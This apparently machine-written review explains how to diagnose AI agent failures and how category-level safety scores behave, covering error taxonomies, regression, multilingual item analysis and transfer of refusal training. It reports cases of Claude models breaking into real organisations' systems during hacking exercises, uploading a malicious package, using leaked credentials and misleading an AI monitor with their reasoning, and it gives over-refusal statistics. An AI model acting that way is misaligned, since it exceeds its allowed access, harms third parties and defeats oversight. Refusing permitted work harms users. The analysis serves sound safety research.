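If each failure gets only one label, tool errors are the most common problem, and the developer starts repairing tools. If each failure gets every label that applies, skipped searches are the most common, but they look like two problems because two labels describe them. Merging those two labels gives 40 skipped searches under either rule. The second column adds up to 150 because some failures have more than one label. Every skipped search is counted twice there, so skipped searches account for 40% of failures but 53% of labels.

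In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) present a taxonomy of agent errors and use it to annotate 148 agent runs, in which they found 841 errors. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, point out that TRAIL's definitions of goal deviation and instruction non-compliance describe the same failure, although one counts as a planning error and the other as a reasoning error. In one run, the agent skipped a planned search and answered from memory. The annotators gave that step both labels, with high severity for one and medium for the other.

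The annotations are also inconsistent about where an error happened. In another run, a model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool's step twice, then blamed the model's step for the same mistake. A developer who counted errors by location might try to repair a tool that worked correctly. Madvil and colleagues illustrate these problems with individual runs, so it isn't clear how common they are.

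### Primary causes and missing labels

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, another widely used taxonomy, built from seven systems in which several AI agents work together. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished work. A low correlation between groups like these would suggest that they capture different failures. A positive correlation is harder to interpret, because every kind of failure has more chances to occur in a long run. For example, if two unrelated failures each occur in 10% of short runs and 50% of long runs, and half the runs are long, the correlation between them (phi) is 0.19. Analysts should therefore compare runs of similar length before inferring a shared cause.

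One compromise between the two counting rules is to record every label and then choose a primary one. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports primary and secondary MAST modes separately. People checked 40 runs and agreed with the AI judge's exact primary label in 87.5% of them. Choosing the primary cause can still be the difficult part. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators agreed less on the primary category (kappa 0.62) than on the type of step that went wrong (kappa 0.81).

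A taxonomy can also lack the right label. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 failures reported on the software platform GitHub and judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them. A cruder method, which compared the two taxonomies type by type, counted 33 such failures. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 cases, so the exact share is uncertain, but an annotator without an "other" option would have had to force many of these failures into the nearest category.

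Even a correct label may not identify the cause, because the same fault can occur in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs for three models. These are the shares in which the agent wrongly approved faulty work:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

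Almost all of GPT-OSS-120B's failures contain this fault, but half of its successes do too, so the fault often doesn't prevent success. The difference between these two rates is better evidence that the fault causes failures than the rate among failures alone, although difficult tasks might cause both the fault and the failures.

The right label can also depend on what comes next. In *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators label each sentence of a model's reasoning by its role. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging risk if the model then refuses, and as "performative safety" if it goes on to help, so an annotator who saw only the warning would have to guess which label applies.

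When the evidence can't settle what caused a failure, the record should show that. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. One of its taxonomies marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and editors can upgrade or downgrade a cause later (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

### A mistake or recklessness?

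Anthropic published a diagnosis in July 2026 that needed this kind of revision within six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left it open. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation.

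In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

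The two readings lead to different predictions, which Anthropic tested. If the model had made an honest mistake, the evidence in front of it should have looked simulated, and clearer signs of a real system should have stopped it.

The researchers showed each tool output from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly did so in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the original model often didn't address the question. But it attributed 72% of the outputs to a simulation, while the fresh copies attributed at most 21% to one. The model could recognise the evidence, so inability doesn't explain the mistake.

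The researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. When they added more realistic details, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without those details. It abandoned the original upload route only when a line explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

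Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In unedited reruns, it accessed the company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%, with nearly all of that access read-only, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. A single label such as "unauthorised access" would cover both models' failures, but the other model mostly ignored signs that its surroundings were real, while Opus 4.7 did not ask whether it had permission.

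Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the actions, but it is less clear whether Mythos 5's reasoning was honest. When asked follow-up questions, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time if told its answer was private and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools for reading its internal activations gave weak evidence of doubts it hadn't written down. Its reasoning also misled an AI monitor, which flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

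Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues' definition doesn't require intent, so reasoning that gave human reviewers the same false impression would qualify. Wu and colleagues' definition requires the model to have believed that its surroundings were real, and there is little evidence that it did. The evidence fits "recklessness, with possible dishonesty about its own beliefs" better than either "deception" or "no deception".

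Each rerun begins partway through a transcript, so what looks like a stable disposition may partly be the model continuing what it was already doing. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it had arranged an independent investigation by the evaluator METR.

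### Two scores competing for the same credit

Investigators can't rerun a category score with one sentence changed, so they often use regression to find out which of two weaknesses explains a bad outcome. Regression estimates how much the outcome changes with each score while the other stays fixed, but overlap between the scores makes those estimates unstable.

Suppose a company has scores for 24 models on deception and strategic deception, and counts users' complaints about being misled. In Petrova and Burden's data, these two scores correlated at 0.932. The variance inflation factor shows how much less certain each coefficient becomes than it would be with unrelated scores:

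variance inflation factor = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.932²) = 7.6

When the correlation *r* between the two scores is 0.932, the variance of each coefficient is 7.6 times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated, so its standard error is about 2.8 times as large. This is because we can tell which measure matters only from models that score differently on the two, and there are few such models when the correlation is this high.

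Suppose both scores matter equally, each with a coefficient of 0.36 when all variables have a standard deviation of 1, and together they explain half the variation in complaints. A typical 95% interval for either coefficient would run from −0.53 to 1.25. In one sample of models, only deception might seem to matter, while in another, strategic deception might seem to reduce complaints. But the interval for the sum of the coefficients, 0.72, would run from 0.39 to 1.05. The company can be confident that the two scores together predict complaints, but it can't tell how much each contributes.

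The company would need about 160 independent models to estimate each coefficient as precisely as it could with 24 models if the scores were unrelated. If deception causes all the complaints but its score is less reliable than the strategic deception score, regression will wrongly attribute some of the effect to strategic deception. The company would do better to combine the scores, or to change one behaviour through training and see whether complaints change.

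### When a category score beats the total

A developer who only wants to know how well a model handles cybercrime requests, for example, may still learn more from the benchmark's total score than from its cybercrime score. This can happen when the cybercrime score is noisy and the categories overlap heavily.

The statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test for this in 2008, for educational exams that report scores by topic. It concerns the true category score, meaning the score a model would get without noise, and compares how much of its variation each observed score can predict:

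- **Category score:** its reliability.
- **Total score:** the squared correlation between the total and the true category score.

The category score is worth reporting only if its figure is higher.

In an invented benchmark, four categories have equal weight, equal reliability *R* and the same observed correlation *c* with one another. If each category score has a variance of 1, the total's figure is:

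(*R* + 3*c*)² ÷ (4*R* × (1 + 3*c*))

With a reliability of 0.80 and a true correlation of 0.75 between categories, the observed correlation is 0.60. The total's figure is then 2.6² ÷ (3.2 × 2.8), or 0.75, which is below 0.80, so the category score passes. The table shows how easily this result changes.

| Reliability of each category | True correlation between categories | Predicted by category score | Predicted by total | Report the category? |
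|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Just |

The last two rows could describe the same benchmark before and after its makers double the number of items. A category may therefore fail the test because it has too few prompts, so failure doesn't prove that two categories are one construct. Stewart and colleagues' estimates for HarmBench's harm domains, apart from copyright, were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85, where the test result may well depend on reliability.

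A weighted mix can predict better than either score alone. In the third row, the best estimate weights the category's own score at 0.41 and each of the other three at 0.14, and predicts 73% of the variation. If a model is two standard deviations below average on cybercrime but average elsewhere, the mix estimates its cybercrime score at only about 0.8 standard deviations below average. That is sensible if most such low scores are noise, but it would understate a rare, real weakness. Haberman's test has the same limitation because it concerns average accuracy across models. A regulator worried about one dangerous model should test it on more cybercrime prompts instead of relying on the total.

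### Four sources of one failure rate

A category score can also be low for reasons unrelated to the category. MultiJail contains the same prompts in ten languages, so a poor score for theft could come from a weak model, hard prompts, a difficult language or a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues extended the 2PL to separate these:

P(safe) = σ(*a* × ((θ + δ) − (*b* + γ + τ)))

As before, *a* is the item's discrimination. The other terms are:

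- θ, the model's general robustness, and δ, its adjustment for a particular language
- *b*, the prompt's difficulty in English
- γ, the language's difficulty across all prompts
- τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. The τ term measures DIF, with languages as the groups.

In an invented example, a prompt has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5, and a model has a robustness of 2. The chance of a safe response in English is σ(1.5 × (2 − 0.5)), or 90%. In Swahili, δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.9, which lowers robustness to 1.8 and raises difficulty to 1.7. The chance falls to σ(1.5 × (1.8 − 1.7)), or 54%. Of the total shift of 1.4, 0.9 is specific to this prompt in this language, so developers should check the translation before retraining the model on Swahili.

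Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek, and two from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Earlier studies had led researchers to expect the most failures in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. A single failure rate for all ten languages would not show that these 22 configurations did worst in English.

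Separate rates for each language would be enough to reveal this failure, but the statistical model also helps show whether unusual prompts explain it. The Grok versions that don't reason before answering had an average robustness of −0.36, compared with an average of 0.92 across all configurations, and their adjustments for other languages were mostly positive. This points to a weakness in these versions, especially in English, more than to a few odd prompts. The results don't explain why training produced the weakness.

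Models might also look safe in Bengali because they don't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses and found that only 2.2% showed it hadn't understood. The failure rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in the low-resource languages.

The reversal is less widespread than "22 of 61" suggests, because those configurations could represent as few as six base models. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations also failed most often in English. Eight of the Grok configurations had dropped out of this group and eight GPT configurations had joined it, so the replication was less close than the matching totals imply.

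The τ estimates are more directly relevant to harm categories. Prompts with unusually high difficulty in a particular language were concentrated in theft, property crime and weapons, and were less common in discrimination. Some of these prompts were mistranslated. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned drugging a drink into stealing one. If a model explains how to warm up a car, a judge may count the harmless answer as a failure on theft because the model didn't refuse. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the most extreme cases, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

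Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions or slurs, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a perfect translation can change what a prompt tests.

Dividing failures in this way requires assumptions. Raising γ by 0.5 for Swahili and lowering every Swahili τ by 0.5 leaves all the predictions unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the data alone whether the language is difficult or the individual translations are. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike across languages, kept their τ values close to zero, and assumed that most other τ values were small. Lists of the 100 highest τ values made with different reference languages overlapped far more than chance would predict,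 but two lists typically shared only about 55 entries, so a high τ is a good reason to inspect a prompt but isn't enough to conclude that it's faulty.

The researchers also tested how well the full model predicted hidden results. When they hid a random fifth of the data, it had an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.894 for the best simpler method. When they hid an entire language, its AUC was 0.875, while simpler methods that relied on each language's past results did no better than chance. But when they hid all the models from one developer, its AUC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 achieved by looking up how often other models had failed the same prompt in the same language. For a new developer's model, the decomposition may therefore help to locate a problem, but the lookup better predicts which prompts will fail.

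## Choosing between a targeted and a general fix

Suppose a developer has confirmed that its chatbot handles requests about fraud badly, and that the low score isn't due to a bad translation or an unreliable judge. The developer can train the model on fraud alone, which is a targeted mitigation, or on harmful requests of every kind. The choice depends on whether training against one category improves the model's behavior in the others, worsens it or has no effect.

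A high correlation between two category scores doesn't answer this question. Scores can correlate perfectly across models even if training on one category has no effect on the other, as in the earlier example of hate and privacy training. Correlation is also symmetric, whereas training on fraud might improve hate scores without the reverse being true. Finally, transfer depends on the training method, but the correlation is the same whichever method the developer picks.

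### The transfer matrix

The developer can measure the effect directly. A transfer matrix has one row for each category used in training and one column for each category tested:

entry in row *i*, column *j* = score on category *j* after training on category *i* − score on category *j* before training

The diagonal entries show whether each fix works on its own target, and the rest show how it affects the other categories. The matrix also needs a column for harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score well in every other column.

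In this invented example, a chatbot initially refuses 70% of hateful requests, 60% of requests about fraud, 65% of requests about weapons and 5% of harmless requests. The entries are changes in percentage points.

| Trained on | Hate | Fraud | Weapons | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | +20 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fraud | +25 | +32 | +28 | +40 |
| Weapons | +3 | +15 | +25 | +2 |

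Training on fraud looks like the best choice by far only if the last column is ignored, because it makes the chatbot refuse 45% of harmless requests. Refusals rise more for harmless requests than for hate or weapons, so there is no sign that the chatbot has learned anything about either category. Training on weapons transfers in the way a developer would want, since it also helps with fraud and adds very few refusals of harmless requests. Training on hate is a clean targeted fix. Even if the three scores correlated at 0.9 across thirty other chatbots, the developer couldn't predict from that which of these rows to expect.

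If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful and split evenly among the three categories, training on fraud prevents about 28 more harmful answers and makes the model refuse 3,960 more harmless requests. The real number of extra refusals would probably be lower, because tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look harmful, and most ordinary requests don't look harmful.

A few additions make the matrix easier to trust. A control row for a model trained only on harmless examples shows what fine-tuning does by itself. Repeating each run shows how much the entries vary by chance. Including the starting scores helps too, because a category that begins at 98% can't gain more than two points.

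In a related design, called leave-one-category-out, a model is trained on every category except one and then tested on the one left out. This shows whether a developer can safely skip that category in training, while a row of the matrix shows how well training on a single category generalizes to the others.

### A political fix that spread too far

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model that refuses to write political propaganda but still answers ordinary questions about politics. They told Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 manipulative political requests, kept the responses that a classifier recognised as refusals, and trained the model on them, a method called self-distillation. They then tested the trained model on three general benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench, and on the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, many of which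 sound dangerous.

| | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% | 79.5% |
| Unsafe answers on the general benchmarks | 26.3% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 2.0% | 74.0% | 13.2% |

In the middle column, training on politics almost eliminates unsafe answers about everything else, but it also makes the model refuse nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the two effects.

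The last column suggests that most of the apparent transfer was over-refusal. When training included 5,000 harmless examples, the model still refused most political manipulation, but unsafe answers elsewhere fell by only 7.8 points instead of 26.1. The two runs also differ in length and in how the researchers replaced failed refusals, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large change.

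A model can have a low rate of unsafe answers without refusing everything. López-Ávila and colleagues cite an earlier method, ThinkSafe, which trained the same model on many kinds of harmful requests. The resulting model's unsafe rates on the same three benchmarks averaged 5.6%, and it refused only 1.2% of harmless XSTest requests. The test conditions may not have been identical, but a developer who wants a general fix would probably do better to use broad training data than to train on one category and hope the effect spreads to others.

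The study also shows that over-refusal can be topic-specific. The researchers wrote pairs of requests on the same political subject, one manipulative and one harmless. In one pair, the manipulative request asks the model to condemn a border agency's enforcement of a refugee policy, and the harmless one asks what role the agency played in that policy. The model in the last column refused 53.0% of the harmless requests. Adding about 5,000 harmless political examples to its training cut this to 4.6%, while refusal of the manipulative requests fell only from 90.6% to 87.8%. The XSTest figure stayed at 13.2%, so a developer who tracked only XSTest would not have noticed the political over-refusal or its reduction. Each harm category therefore needs its own harmless test requests, preferably ones that resemble harmful requests.

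### A measured matrix

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, October 2026) provides the closest thing to a real transfer matrix. It tested whether models refuse harmful requests to point at something in a picture. Marking an object can do harm even if the model writes nothing, because a robot or a program might act on the answer. The requests covered direct harm, social bias (such as picking out which person in a photo uses drugs) and robot safety.

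The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on direct harm, on social bias or on both, but never on robot safety. The training also included harmless requests for the model to answer, except in the last row. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused. The last column is from MOSSBench, a separate set of harmless questions about images.

| Training | Direct harm | Social bias | Robot safety | Harmless questions |
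|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Direct harm | 93.5 | 73.4 | 82.9 | 26.3 |
| Social bias | 78.5 | 90.7 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Both | 96.5 | 92.8 | 68.9 | 24.7 |
| Both, without the harmless requests | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 91.3 |

Training on one domain helped in the others. Bias training raised refusals of direct harm by 68.8 points, not far short of the 83.8 points from training on direct harm itself. Blanket refusal doesn't explain this, because neither single-domain model refused more than 4% of harmless pointing requests. By contrast, the model in the last row scored best on all three kinds of harm but did show blanket refusal, rejecting every harmless pointing request in the social bias test.

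Training on direct harm raised refusals in robot safety by 78.0 points, while training on bias raised them by only 20.7. The difference is plausible because asking a robot to injure someone is a kind of direct harm. But the direct-harm training also had 70 refusals to learn from and the bias training had 50, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

Shayegani and colleagues conclude that neither model trained on a single domain matches the coverage of the model trained on both. That is true for direct harm and social bias, but on robot safety the model trained only on direct harm did 14 points better than the one trained on both. The robot safety test has only 164 requests and the table gives one training run per row, so the gap may not be reliable. Still, adding a second category to the training doesn't guarantee a better result on a third.

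The large gains may partly reflect the output format. Before any training, the model refused 78.0% of direct-harm requests when asked to answer in words, but only 9.7% when asked to point. It could apparently already recognise the harm, and may mainly have needed to learn that it could refuse to point. After bias training, which included no refusals of written questions, written refusals rose only from 78.0% to 81.5% for direct harm and fell from 88.8% to 83.2% for bias. But format can't explain all of the gains, because training on direct harm raised written refusals for robot safety from 45.7% to 89.0%.

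Format also limited transfer in one direction, from written answers to pointing. When the safety examples were all written questions and answers, the model's refusals of pointing requests fell below their starting rate, to between 0% and 3% in all three domains. Training only on pointing raised refusals in both formats, but the model then refused 55.0% of the harmless MOSSBench questions. The two tests aren't equally strong, because there were only 20 written refusals and 100 for pointing. Even so, a developer whose product controls a robot shouldn't count on a chatbot's safety training to carry over to the robot.

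### From one agent task to another

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested whether what an AI agent learns on one task transfers to another. The researchers trained two versions of an agent on a task called Validation. One learned to complete the task, and the other also learned to respect limits on what it was allowed to do. They then gave both versions a different task, called Allocation.

The first version broke a restriction for gain in 28 of 62 runs (45.2%), and the second in 17 of 62 (27.4%). The second version also did more useful work when the agents had wider permissions, scoring 0.646 against 0.572, so it hadn't just become more cautious. This is clearer evidence of transfer than the political study. But the second version had no violations in 48 attempts at the task it was trained on, so much of the benefit didn't carry over. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because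 there were so few runs.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models this way on 100 HarmBench requests and tested them on 100 others. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B under ten hand-written jailbreak prompts. Circuit Breaker changes the model's activations on harmful responses. Safe Unlearning makes those responses less likely and teaches the model to refuse.

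| Method | Attack success, trained requests | Attack success, new requests | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 56.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Circuit Breaker | 4.0% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.1% | 0.8% | 29.6% |

The protection spread to new requests almost perfectly. The effect on harmless requests depended on the training method. Circuit Breaker barely changed how often they were refused, while Safe Unlearning raised the refusal rate more than sevenfold. A transfer matrix therefore depends on the training method as well as the categories, and a developer who changes the method has to measure the matrix again.

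The researchers split the requests at random, so both halves could contain cybercrime, for example, and the experiment doesn't test transfer between categories, despite the paper's title. Their check on AIR-Bench 2024, with 15 requests in each of 16 risk categories, is more informative. Under attack, the model trained with Safe Unlearning did worse on discrimination, hate and several categories where the harm depends on context or policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these harms don't depend on specific knowledge that a model could forget. Fifteen requests per category is too few for precise estimates, but the explanation makes sense, because instructions for different crimes tend to share steps that a biased ranking of job applicants doesn't involve.

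*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) argues that different harms need different kinds of unlearning. When the researchers trained on toxic text using a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. Their own method, which targets signals of toxicity in several layers of the model, reduced it by 6–24%. This is good evidence that one technique may not suit every category. The results don't show whether removing dangerous knowledge affects a model's toxicity, because the researchers trained the models for each goal separately.

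### When the fix damages the model

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four mitigation methods to ten small models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession bias one at a time. They tested all four kinds of bias after each of the 160 interventions. The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other kinds of bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of tests.

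These figures sound like evidence that reducing one bias increases another, but the score mixes two things:

score = coherence × min(*s*, 100 − *s*) ÷ 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a sensible sentence above an unrelated one, and *s* is the percentage in which it ranks a stereotype above its opposite. With a coherence of 90 and an *s* of 60, the score is 72. If coherence falls to 80 and *s* stays at 60, the score falls to 64 because the model has become worse at language, even though it is no more biased.

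The averages fit that explanation. Interventions against racial bias lowered the profession score by 3.20 points, and interventions against profession bias lowered it by 3.16. The two figures would be unlikely to be so close if the damage came from a specific link between race and profession. But Chand and colleagues also found that stereotypes sometimes increased in other categories, so some spillover is probably real. Developers should still report coherence and bias separately, for the same reason that harmless requests need their own column.

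### Adjusting one kind of refusal

Some methods keep a fix mostly confined to its target. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin each refusal with a marker for its reason, such as safety or missing information. The developer can then raise or lower the threshold for one marker without retraining the model, which changes that kind of refusal with little effect on the others. In contrast, when Joad and colleagues steered a model's activations, steering for any of 11 kinds of refusal had much the same effect. The results may differ because Jain and colleagues trained the model to keep the reasons apart. However, all safety refusals share one marker, so their study doesn't show that a developer could adjust hate and fraud separately.

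Park and colleagues found both general and category-specific harm signals, which may explain why training on one harm category often transfers only partly to others. Training that lowers a shared threshold for refusal should affect other categories more than training that improves recognition of one category. Their experiments didn't involve training, so this is still a hypothesis.

If safety training in one harm category transfers only partly to others, a small number of safety examples should work better when spread across categories. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by adding safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the model scored 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 1.32 with 150 spread evenly across harm categories. With 500 examples, both approaches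 scored 0.64, so spreading them evenly helped a little only when there were few. Too many safety examples also made the model refuse harmless requests.

### One fix or many

The case for a general fix rests on Petrova and Burden's suggestion that training on one behaviour may improve others. They also suggest that future tests could measure a few well-chosen behaviours instead of all of them. The second suggestion is easier to defend because it only requires scores to keep predicting one another, which is what a correlation measures. But it could fail once developers train on the chosen behaviours, because those scores might improve without the others.

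The suggestion about training needs evidence of transfer, and the results above provide some. Training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request can make it refuse other kinds, sometimes quite different ones. But none of these experiments shows that refusal training makes a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, as a fix for all 37 behaviours would have to. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can cause broader bad behaviour, but good behaviour might not spread in the same way.

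Petrova and Burden's scores also show where general training falls short. Robustness to attacks was the weakest category for 14 of their 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, averaged 4.88 out of 5 on safety and 4.03 on robustness. Correlations don't depend on average scores, so there can be a strong general factor even when nearly every model has the same weakness. A targeted fix makes the most sense for a shared weakness like this. Petrova and Burden instead recommend one for self-preservation because it doesn't follow the general factor, but neither a weak nor a strong correlation can establish whether improvements transfer.

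Other researchers want separate scores because a general rise in refusal can look like an improvement even if the model is refusing legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates alone misrank models on questions about biological research, where many legitimate requests sound dangerous. The study therefore also tested 19 models on 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Even on these, the refusal rate across models was only between 48.9% and 70.0%, depending on the prompt.

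The transfer evidence strongly supports this concern, but it doesn't show that every harm category needs its own score. In the political study and in the last row of the image study, scores improved for every kind of harm at once. The problem appeared in the scores on harmless requests, so dividing harm into more categories wouldn't have exposed it. Separate harm scores are still useful because they show how far training on one harm transfers to others. After bias training, the image model refused 90.7% of biased requests but only 25.6% of those about robot safety, a gap that an average would have hidden.

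### A decision table

A developer can combine the evidence on correlation and transfer for any pair of categories. In the table below, transfer counts as present if training on one category improves the other by more than variation between repeated runs and the change in the control row would explain, without a similar rise in refusals of harmless requests. If training on one category makes the other worse, the developer should train on both together or try another method, whatever the correlation.

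| Correlation across models | Transfer | Sensible action | Side effect to monitor | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | Use one fix for both, with some examples from each category | Refusal of harmless requests close to either category | Whether the transfer survives when training includes more harmless examples |
| High | Absent | Train on each category separately, even though the scores usually agree | The untrained category falling behind unnoticed | Whether capability, a shared judge or similar training at many companies explains the correlation |
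| Low | Present | Use one fix, but keep testing both categories | A gain that disappears in a later version of the model | Whether noise or saturation hid a stronger correlation, and whether the transfer also occurs in other models |
| Low | Absent | Use a targeted fix and report both scores | Loss of general ability, and refusal of harmless requests in the targeted category | Whether the test had enough prompts and training runs to detect transfer |
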